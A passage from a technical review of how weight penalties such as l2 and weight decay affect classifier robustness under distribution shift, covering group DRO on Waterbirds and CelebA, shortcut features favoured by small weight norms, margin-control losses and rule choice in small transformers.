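| Best for the shifted data | 93.7% | 90.5% |

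The strongest possible penalty lowers accuracy by 7 points before the shift and raises it by 18 points afterwards. Miller and colleagues' simulation, with 100 to 2,000 training examples, showed the same pattern. The logistic and ridge models that did well after the shift were those with stronger l2 penalties, while logistic regression with an l1 penalty did not do well. An l1 penalty favours a few large weights, which have a larger l2 norm than many small weights with the same sum of absolute values. The result also fits the rule that the penalty should match the shift, since the noise was equally strong in every direction.

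The outcome changes if the added noise has the same pattern of variances as the original data. All the variances then grow by the same factor, so the value inside Φ shrinks in the same proportion for every classifier. The most accurate classifier before the shift is still the most accurate afterwards, so a penalty can help only by reducing overfitting. In a test on small photographs, Miller and colleagues also found that accuracy before the shift predicted accuracy afterwards much better with this kind of noise than with noise of equal strength in every direction.

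In Miller and colleagues' shift, the added noise carries no information about the label, so the quiet features become less useful and smaller weights on them are correct. The ridge example differs because the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same, and the extra variation along the weak direction changes the outcome itself. The true coefficient is 3, so a model that has shrunk it to 0.6 misses most of that change.

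## Bird and face classifiers with rare groups: strong penalties in Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers can calculate the effect of a penalty in ridge regression from a formula, but for a deep network they have to train with and without the penalty and compare the results. Sagawa and colleagues did this for shifts in the mix of groups, which the sensitivity inequality doesn't cover.

### The data

In each of the three datasets, the label is spuriously correlated with another attribute. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group.

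| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Tell blond from dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow but contain a negation word |

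Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, compared with half in the test set. They weighted each group by its share of the training set when calculating average accuracy, so the average measures in-distribution accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, an image network, for the first two datasets and BERT, a language model, for the third. Both models had already been trained on large general datasets, and the researchers trained them further for each task.

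### Average loss and worst-group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises

max over groups g of (average training loss in group g).

Suppose a network has a loss of 0.05 on 99 percent of the examples and 2 on a rare group that makes up the other 1 percent. Its average loss is about 0.07. A second network with a loss of 0.1 in both groups has a higher average loss but a far lower worst-group loss. The first network ranks higher under average-loss training, and the second ranks higher under group DRO.

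The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Group DRO therefore protects against any change in the mixture of groups, but not against changes within a group. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for the inputs the network classifies after training.

The algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses and updates the network in proportion to these weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that this was more stable than an earlier method that picked the worst group at each step.

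A network that fits every training example is nearly optimal for both objectives, because if the loss is close to zero on every example, it is also close to zero in every group. With the usual settings, both kinds of training reached at least 99 percent training accuracy in every group, but both had a worst-group accuracy of only 41.1 percent on new CelebA images.

Waterbirds was a partial exception, because Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher even though both networks classified every training image correctly. Many different networks can fit the same training data, and the objective can affect which one training produces.

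### Results with a strong penalty

The usual strength of the l2 penalty for ResNet-50 is 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, which kept the networks from fitting every training example.

| Dataset | Training objective | Penalty | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average loss | 0.0001 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Average loss | 1.0 | 95.7% | 21.3% |
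| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 0.0001 | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 1.0 | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Average loss | 0.0001 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Average loss | 0.1 | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 0.0001 | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 0.1 | 93.5% | 86.7% |

In these experiments, the strong penalty harmed the rare groups under average-loss training and helped them only under group DRO. A network under a strong penalty can't fit every training example, and errors on a rare group add little to the average loss. Under average-loss training, worst-group accuracy on the training data fell to 35.7 percent for Waterbirds and 40.4 percent for CelebA, while under group DRO it stayed at 97.5 and 93.4 percent.

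The penalty also brought training accuracy closer to accuracy on new images. For group DRO on CelebA, the worst-group gap shrank from 58.9 points to 6.7. The strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy there by 45.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.2. On Waterbirds, the gain was 7.7 points and the loss was 0.8.

An engineer who validates on average accuracy could easily choose the wrong penalty. With average-loss training on CelebA, the strong penalty raised average accuracy by one point but lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the training set, so even a 38.7-point fall in their accuracy would lower the average by only about 0.45 points. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a similar trade-off exists in regularised regression, where relying on a misleading feature can reduce the loss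 on data from the training source.

However, part of the difference between the results with weak and strong penalties may come from the learning rate. ResNet-50 contains normalisation layers, and when Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty, they also had to lower the learning rate, by a factor of 100 for Waterbirds and 10 for CelebA. The comparison between the two objectives at the same penalty doesn't have this problem.

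### Correcting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, the classifier was 15.4 points less accurate on new images than on training images for the smallest Waterbirds group, but only 1 point less accurate for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen by validation. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group.

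This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. On CelebA, where the gaps between groups were more even, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO when the groups aren't known exactly. On CelebA, they replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO was still 78.9 percent accurate on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7 percent when it used gender. The method can therefore tolerate some mistakes in defining the groups, at least when a related attribute is available.

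### Early stopping and other substitutes

A strong penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. Early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted all the data, did help group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.7 percent after three passes through the training data, compared with 66.4 percent after 20, and its average accuracy was 0.6 points lower. With average-loss training, worst-group accuracy was about 66 percent either way.

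Early stopping also worked for the image networks trained with group DRO. After one pass through the training data, their worst-group accuracy was 86.0 percent on Waterbirds and 88.3 percent on CelebA. This was slightly higher than with the strong penalty, but average accuracy was 3.4 and 1.7 points lower. Like the penalty, early stopping worked poorly with average-loss training, which does nothing to protect rare groups, and worst-group accuracy was 6.7 and 25.0 percent.

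Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, offer a general explanation. Changing the training objective directly affects only a network's behaviour on the training data, so the change is useful only if that behaviour carries over to new data. They call for a training method under which any measurement of the network's behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, has nearly the same average on training and new examples. Accuracy in a particular group is one such measurement, so if this condition holds, protecting a rare group in training also protects it in use.

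They prove that differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the trained network, guarantees a form of this condition. With privacy parameter ε, and ignoring a second parameter that is usually tiny, the average gap is at most

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

This bound is 5 percentage points for ε = 0.1, but 46 points for ε = 1 and 76 points for ε = 2. Many of the CelebA experiments used ε values from 2 to 12, so the guarantee is too loose to explain the good results on its own.

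Kulynych and colleagues replaced the l2 penalty with random noise added to each training step. When they sampled the rare CelebA groups more often, worst-group accuracy was 84.9 percent with noise and 82.4 percent with the penalty. With group DRO, noise did 1.2 points worse than the penalty on CelebA and 2.1 points better on MultiNLI. Keeping weights small is therefore one of several ways to stop a network from memorising rare examples, and others can work about as well.

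### Larger networks and discarded data

If memorising the training data causes the problem, the problem should be worse in larger networks. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), using reweighting, which scales each example's loss so that all groups count equally. On CelebA, their smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4 percent. Networks large enough to fit every training example scored below 40 percent, although their average accuracy was higher. A stronger penalty raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy in the large networks, but had little effect on either measure in small networks.

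Reweighting fails in large networks for much the same reason as group DRO, since a loss of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. As the l2 penalty approaches zero, a linear classifier that can separate the training data approaches the same threshold with or without reweighting. This is the threshold farthest from the nearest examples, and counting an example ten times doesn't change its distance from the threshold. The smallest classifier weights that fit the data may also favour a shortcut.

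Discarding examples can change which ones are nearest. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 percent of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset had an average accuracy of 88.9 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 84.9 percent. The best small network trained with reweighting on all the data had almost the same average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 10.5 points lower.

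*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that this kind of balancing can help a linear classifier when the features have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). A larger group then tends to contain more extreme examples, which can shift the threshold in a way that makes it worse for the smaller groups.

### Simple balancing with tuned weight decay

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues asked how much of group DRO's advantage remains when every method is well tuned. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of settings, including weight decay from 0.0001 to 1, and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They used the three datasets above and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments.

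| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group | Loss with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 9.4 points |
| Sampling rare groups more often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 12.0 points |
| Discarding data to balance groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 10.3 points |

The last column shows the average drop in worst-group accuracy across the four datasets when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only the weakest weight decay and no early stopping. The drop was large for every method except discarding data. They removed strong decay and early stopping together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

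The three methods that use group labels in training performed similarly on the two image datasets. Discarding data was also much faster, since a balanced Waterbirds training set contains only 224 images. On MultiNLI, group DRO clearly outperformed the other two. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discards too much useful data there to remove the influence of negation words, which appear in only a small share of the sentences.

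For group DRO, the best weight decay was 1.0 on Waterbirds but only 0.0001 on CelebA, where training stopped after about 15 passes through the data. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.9 percent, almost the same as the 86.7 percent that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues obtained with a weight decay of 0.1, so early stopping worked as well there as the strong penalty.

The results for average-loss training are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. On CelebA, the five best runs all used a weight decay of 0.1, and the best reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7 percent. The earlier paper reported 37.8 percent at the same nominal strength. The choice of stopping point can't easily explain all of this difference, because average-loss training reached only 47.8 percent when Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tuned both the penalty and the stopping point.

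The learning rate may be part of the explanation. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high in their best run, so the same nominal decay shrank the weights about ten times as fast. *Rank2Replace* (2026) found that the effect of weight decay on group DRO also depended on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased worst-group accuracy from 53.4 to 58.2 percent. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same change reduced it from 58.3 to 49.3 percent.

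In *Elastic Representation*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied weight decay only to the last layer of a network trained on the average loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent with decay and 70.0 percent without it, but average accuracy was 89.7 percent with decay and 97.1 percent without it. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was almost the same with and without decay. The figures without decay came from earlier papers, so other training details may have contributed to the differences. A penalty without group protection can help, do nothing or cause serious harm, depending on the data and the other settings.

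All these methods also benefited from group labels in the validation data. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. An engineer who can label groups in only a small part of the data may therefore gain most by using those labels to choose the penalty and the stopping point.

### Large pretrained models

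Better pretrained networks leave less for a penalty to correct. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 89.3 percent on Waterbirds and 94.1 percent on CelebA for ViT-B/16, a newer kind of image network, after ordinary average-loss training. The CelebA figure is higher than any group DRO result with ResNet-50 described above. On MultiNLI, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) found much higher worst-group accuracy with the newer language model DeBERTa-v3 than with BERT. Neither comparison varied the penalty, so they don't show whether a stronger one would have helped further.

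Newer networks can still memorise rare examples. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned recent pretrained image networks and BERT until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. They balanced the classes, which requires class labels such as "blond" but not labels for the groups within each class. When they sampled the smaller class more often to balance the data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments rose at first, then collapsed to about what it was without balancing. Well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. Larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable balancing method.

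*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) instead retrains only the last layer, using held-out data in which rare groups are well represented. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.3 percent for this method, 91.6 percent for group DRO and 70.8 percent for average-loss training. Ordinary training had evidently already produced features that could identify the birds, but the last layer gave them too little weight relative to the background. A uniform penalty on all the weights does not address that imbalance directly.

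The evidence for stronger decay in large language models comes from a narrower test. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using a modified group DRO that gives persistently difficult groups more weight without giving the others less. In a 3-billion-parameter model, increasing weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced validation loss in all nine groups, most of all in one of the hardest. Fodeh and colleagues describe the spread between groups as roughly halved, but their figures show a fall of about a third, from 0.12 to 0.08.

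They measured this effect in loss, which covers all of the model's output, including formatting, so the gains in correct labels may not be as large. In a separate comparison, Fodeh and colleagues found that standard group DRO lowered the same model's average validation loss across groups but made its labels less accurate than ordinary training did.

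## Shortcut features that a small weight norm prefers

On Waterbirds and CelebA, strong penalties sometimes harmed rare groups when training minimised the average loss. Small weights may be part of the cause. A shortcut can fit most of the training data with less weight than the stable features need, which are those whose link to the label holds after the shift. Limiting the weight norm can therefore make a classifier rely more on the shortcut, even if the stable features could classify every example correctly.

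### Why the smallest separating weights use a shortcut

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied deliberately easy problems. The stable features fully determine the label, and the shortcut takes only two values, such as grass or sand behind a cow or a camel. If a classifier relies on the shortcut in these problems, the cause can't be noise in the stable features, which is a common explanation for such reliance.

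In the simplest version, one stable feature equals the label y, and the shortcut equals y in most examples and −y in the rest. The smallest weights that keep every margin at 1 or more are 1 on the stable feature and 0 on the shortcut, so the classifier ignores the shortcut.

Real examples vary in difficulty, which changes the result. Suppose that in one example out of 200 the stable feature is only 0.2y. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the shortcut matches the label in 950. About five of these will be hard, while the other 50 probably include no hard example at all. With weight w₁ on the stable feature and w₂ on the shortcut, the margins require

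0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 (hard examples with a matching shortcut),
w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 (easy examples with a misleading shortcut).

A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 5. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are about 1.67 on the stable feature and 0.67 on the shortcut, with an l2 norm of 1.8. The shortcut provides most of the margin on the hard examples, so the stable feature needs only enough weight to outweigh the shortcut on the easy examples where it misleads. If the shortcut reverses, the margin of a hard example falls from 1 to −0.33, and the classifier gets it wrong.

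Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Take the smallest stable-feature weights that fit the whole training set, and the smallest that fit only the minority of examples with a misleading shortcut. Let r be the norm of the second divided by the norm of the first. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, its weight w_s in the smallest separating classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

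They call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. If r is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers margins by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify any example whose margin was 1. If r is close to 1, the upper limit on the shortcut's weight is close to zero, and the shortcut does little harm. In the example above, r is 0.2, and the bounds of 0.11 and 4 are too loose to give a useful estimate of the weight.

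### Tests on digits and photographs

To test the argument, Nagarajan and colleagues separated the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They converted each image into 50,000 random nonlinear features, which made the classes linearly separable, and added a two-valued shortcut that always indicated the wrong class in the test data. Test accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the link between shortcut and label in training. Accuracy fell similarly with two classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

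On both datasets, the norm needed to fit the training data grew with the number of examples, as the argument requires. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but they don't prove that the norm must grow.

They also found failures in deep image networks. In one test, they added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the colour matched the class in half the training images. Changing the link between colour and class lowered the network's accuracy by at least 10 points. In another test, they tinted almost all the training pictures of cats and dogs blue and about 20 green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy was at least 20 points lower on green pictures. These tests varied the data rather than a weight penalty, so they show that networks can fail where the geometric argument predicts, but not how much of the failure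 comes from small weights.

### Stopping before the shortcut's weight has faded

Nagarajan and colleagues identified a second cause of reliance on shortcuts, which they call statistical skew, and recommended weight decay as a remedy. The skew appears even in the simplest version of their problem, where the smallest separating weights ignore the shortcut. Gradient descent puts weight on the shortcut early in training because it agrees with the label in most examples, and then takes a very long time to remove its influence.

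With the loss exp(−margin) and a shortcut that is right 95 percent of the time, their equations give

w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 1.9t) and w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 0.1t)

after training for a time t. The shortcut's weight is 37 percent of the stable feature's at t = 100, 18 percent at t = 10,000 and still 11 percent at t = 1,000,000.

Nagarajan and colleagues note that weight decay is known to speed up convergence to the smallest separating weights. But a fixed penalty also changes the solution that training approaches. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖₂² in this example, the shortcut's final weight is 20 percent of the stable feature's for λ = 0.0001, 38 percent for λ = 0.01 and 80 percent for λ = 1. Long training without any penalty leaves the shortcut with a smaller relative weight than all three, so weight decay helps here only if the penalty is extremely weak or fades during training.

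Their experiments confirm that the statistical skew affects neural networks too. They compared a balanced dataset with one that repeated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Repeating examples, like reweighting, leaves the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the repeated data were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, for both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

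### A shortcut on a larger scale

A classifier can give some weight to a shortcut without losing accuracy. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found a linear classifier that used a shortcut and still got every test example right. They therefore looked for conditions under which the shortcut outweighs the stable feature.

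In their artificial data, the stable feature equals the label and the shortcut is 10 or −10. The shortcut's sign matches the label in 90 percent of training examples but only 10 percent of test examples. The other features are random noise. With 300 features and 1,000 training examples, logistic regression fitted the training data perfectly, but its test accuracy was still below 40 percent after 50,000 passes through the data.

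A small weight norm favours the shortcut because of its larger scale. Raising a margin by 1 takes a weight of 1 on the stable feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut, which adds a hundred times less to the squared norm. The classifier fits the training examples where the shortcut is wrong by memorising their noise. This does not help on new examples, which have different noise, so test accuracy was about 90 percent where the shortcut was right and only about 30 percent where it was wrong.

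Puli and colleagues prove that the smallest separating weights rely more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the shortcut has a large enough scale, the shortcut misleads in few examples, and there are enough noise features. However, the constants in their proof require more than 100,000 features for each example with a misleading shortcut, so the theorem doesn't cover their experiments. Those experiments are separate evidence that the problem can occur with far fewer features.

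With 800 features, a weight decay coefficient of 0.00000001 raised test accuracy to about 50 percent. Smaller coefficients made little difference, and larger ones made accuracy worse than it was without decay.

The penalty does harm because, when it is very strong, it makes the classifier follow the shortcut. As the weights approach zero, all examples have nearly the same influence on training, and the weights become proportional to the average of y·x. In these data, that average is about 8 for the shortcut and 1 for the stable feature. The shortcut's values are also ten times as large, so it contributes about 80 to the score for every 1 from the stable feature. Following the shortcut gives an accuracy of about 90 percent before the shift and 10 percent after it.

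Rescaling the shortcut to +1 and −1 would raise post-shift accuracy to about 63 percent under the same very strong penalty. An engineer can easily rescale a column in a table, but not the background of a photograph, which is spread over thousands of pixels.

### A ridge example with two features

A penalty can create reliance on a shortcut even when the features have similar scales. Let the outcome equal a stable feature U with variance 1, and let the shortcut be S = U + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25. After the shift, S = −U + noise. With unlimited training data, ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ‖w‖₂², which gives

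weight on U = (0.25 + λ)/D, weight on S = λ/D, with D = 0.25 + 2.25λ + λ².

In the last two columns of the table, the class is the sign of the outcome, and U and the noise are assumed to be Gaussian.

| λ | Weights on U and S | Squared error before the shift | Squared error after the shift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
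| 0.1 | 0.72 and 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 96.5% | 93.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 and 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 93.7% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 92.4% | 53.2% |

The penalty shifts weight onto the shortcut because splitting a weight between two similar features lowers the sum of squares. Weights of (1, 0) have a squared norm of 1, while (0.5, 0.5) has a squared norm of 0.5 and adds only 0.06 to the squared error before the shift. The shortcut's weight is largest at λ = 0.5. At higher λ, both weights shrink, but the shortcut's share of the total keeps growing, so classification accuracy after the shift keeps falling.

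Ordinary validation would select λ = 0 here, because the outcomes contain no noise and training data are unlimited. With few examples and noisy outcomes, it would often select a positive λ. The penalty would then both reduce overfitting and increase reliance on the shortcut.

### A proposition that the example contradicts

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) conclude in the first proposition of *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that an l2 penalty never increases the absolute weight of a shortcut in a linear model. The example above contradicts this, since the penalty raises that weight from 0 to 0.31.

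They divide the features into known causes of the outcome and a mixture of unknown causes and shortcuts, and the penalty shrinks only the weights on the mixture. The example is the case in their setting where U is an unknown cause and no known cause is relevant.

Their proof correctly rotates the penalised features into uncorrelated directions, and a ridge penalty does shrink the coefficient along each one. But the last step treats each rotated direction as an original feature instead of rotating back. A shortcut's weight is a sum of contributions from several directions, and these contributions can have opposite signs.

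In the example, least squares gives the shortcut two contributions, +0.496 and −0.496, which cancel. With λ = 0.5, ridge regression keeps 81 percent of the first and 19 percent of the second. Both shrink, but their sum rises from zero to 0.31. The proof establishes only that the penalty reduces the overall norm of the penalised weights, which gives no protection against a particular shortcut.

Hong and colleagues' own experiments also contradict the proposition. They created an outcome from two known and two unknown causes and added one shortcut in three different ways:

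- When the shortcut was related only to the known causes, every penalty they tried reduced reliance on it. The model could get the same information from features that the penalty left alone.
- When the shortcut was related to the unknown causes, l1 and l2 penalties increased reliance on it. The l1 penalty moved all the weight to the shortcut, because one feature could replace two.
- When the shortcut was the outcome plus noise, neither penalty reduced reliance on it.

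Results on more realistic data were mixed. In one task, the colour of handwritten digits matched their class in training, but this relationship was reversed in the test. Suitable penalties worked well there, perhaps because the model also had unpenalised features from a network trained to recognise the digits' classes. In a two-class version of MultiNLI, penalties above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut features but also harmed predictions. When the task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care, artificial shortcuts that closely tracked the length of stay were hard to remove with penalties.

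Hong and colleagues conclude that penalties often suppress causal features along with shortcuts. In the two-feature example, λ = 0.5 likewise cuts the weight on the stable feature by more than half. A small weight on a shortcut is not enough to show that a penalty has worked, because the penalty may have weakened everything else as well.

### Different penalties for different features

A more targeted approach gives each feature its own penalty, and Hong and colleagues tested a version in which that penalty is inversely proportional to the feature's estimated causal effect. It was the only method that succeeded in all three of their artificial cases. However, they supplied the estimates themselves, setting the effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature. The result therefore shows that the method can work when the estimates are accurate, but the tests did not examine how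 easily an engineer could obtain such estimates.

The same estimates work well in the two-feature example. A penalty of 0.5 on U and 500 on S gives weights of about 0.67 and 0.0007, and the squared error is 0.11 both before and after the shift. Uniform ridge regression had a slightly lower error before the shift, 0.08, but a far higher one after it. If the estimates are reversed, so that U gets the large penalty, the error is 0.26 before the shift and 2.55 after it. Capping the weights of drifting malware features carries a similar risk, because it also depends on identifying the right features.

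Using fewer features offers a different kind of guarantee. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) consider rules that depend on at most k of n features. They prove that, with enough training examples, every such rule that fits the data will probably also do well after a shift, as long as the distribution of the features used by the true rule and the learned rule stays the same. The other features can change in any way. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

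This argument holds for weights of any size, so it supports ignoring features rather than shrinking their weights. Ignoring other features doesn't protect a sparse classifier that has picked a shortcut, because the shift then changes a feature the classifier uses. The l1 penalty failed this way in Hong and colleagues' second case.

### Penalising outputs instead of weights

Puli and colleagues argue that classifiers rely on shortcuts because training favours large margins. The logistic loss keeps falling as a margin grows, so training can reduce it by making the margins of the majority very large. A classifier that relies on a shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong. Puli and colleagues propose margin control, which uses losses that rise again once a margin becomes too large and so pushes all margins towards the same value.

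One of these losses is

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) + λ·f(x)².

With λ = 0.1, the penalised loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. Pezeshki and colleagues introduced this penalty on the score in 2021 and called it spectral decoupling. They argued that when a network learns one feature first, the remaining gradients become too weak for it to learn others well. Puli and colleagues show that this explanation doesn't apply to their own artificial data, although the penalty works there, and they attribute its success to more equal margins.

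They also prove that if those data have fewer features than examples, a linear classifier with exactly the same margin on every training example must use only the stable feature. In their experiments, margin control reached 100 percent test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data.

The gains were smaller on real data. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over two runs. CivilComments is the dataset of toxic online comments described earlier.

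| Training method | Group labels used for tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | Yes | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Spectral decoupling helped on all three datasets, with or without group labels for tuning. But part of its advantage may come from a weak baseline. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched over settings differently, ordinary training nearly matched spectral decoupling on CelebA and beat it on Waterbirds.

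Puli and colleagues used weight decay in all their runs on real data, so they tested margin control there only in combination with weight limits. They suggest that strong decay with a high learning rate can itself control margins by keeping them from growing. On CelebA, varying these two settings changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. In the best run, the loss was about the same in the rare group as in the rest of the data. This may help explain why strong decay sometimes protected rare groups without any special training objective.

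### Reliance that remains when margins are small

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that large margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning. They studied linear networks on clustered data in which most examples fall in clusters defined by the shortcut.

A very strong penalty on the outputs keeps all the scores close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. A straight line plus a squared penalty has the same shape as a squared loss. Lim and colleagues prove that spectral decoupling then gives the same decisions as training with squared error, which can still favour the shortcut.

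Their formula shows why. Suppose the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, and the examples in every cluster have variance v in each direction. A cluster that contains a share π of the data gets a weight of size

π/(v + π).

If two clusters contain 45 and 5 percent of the data, their weights are 0.98 and 0.83 when v = 0.01, so the small cluster has almost as much influence as the large one. When v = 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05. An l2 penalty of strength λ would replace v with v + λ, making the imbalance worse.

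This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' theorem about equal margins. In their data, the stable feature has no noise, so a linear classifier can give every example exactly the same margin. When examples vary within their clusters, equal margins may be impossible, and the best compromise favours the larger clusters. Lim and colleagues saw the same effect in a small nonlinear network. With a strong output penalty, its decision boundary approached the one that squared-error training produces.

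### Weight decay and the choice of rule in small transformers

In some cases weight decay favours the intended rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule.

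The researchers trained 15 models for each combination of weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01) and depth (one, two or three layers). Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings like those in training. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, and counted the nesting rule's answer as correct.

Weight decay made the nesting rule more common in two-layer models and the counting rule more common in models with one or three layers. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, and without decay some of them classified the test strings by their first symbol alone. Decay replaced this rule with the counting rule, which was wrong on every test string.

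Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that regularisation favours systematic rules, but that the simplest rule depends on the network and its settings. Unlike in the earlier examples, their training data contain no minority that contradicts the counting rule. Nothing in those data shows that the nesting rule is the right one, so weight decay can favour it only if it happens to suit the network's structure.

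## Image classifiers tested on newly collected photographs

Researchers created most of the shortcuts in the previous section, so they knew in advance what would change. When people take new photographs, the lighting, camera, location and subjects can all change at once, and no simple norm describes the difference. Researchers call this a natural shift, and they study it by running existing classifiers on new test images collected for an existing task.

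Many image classifiers start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection of images. Engineers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of their own task. A weight limit can therefore pull the weights either towards zero, as in the previous sections, or towards the values they had before fine-tuning.

*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of models trained on images and text raises accuracy on the new task but severely lowers it on shifted data. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) divides the remedies into penalties that keep a model close to its pretrained version and methods that combine several saved versions, and finds that using both together works better. In *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025), the simplest such penalty, on the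 distance between the new and the pretrained weights, slightly lowered performance on the new task and did not preserve significant performance elsewhere.

Penalties that pull towards zero have a different problem, which is easiest to see in classifiers trained from scratch.

### Shifted accuracy follows a line

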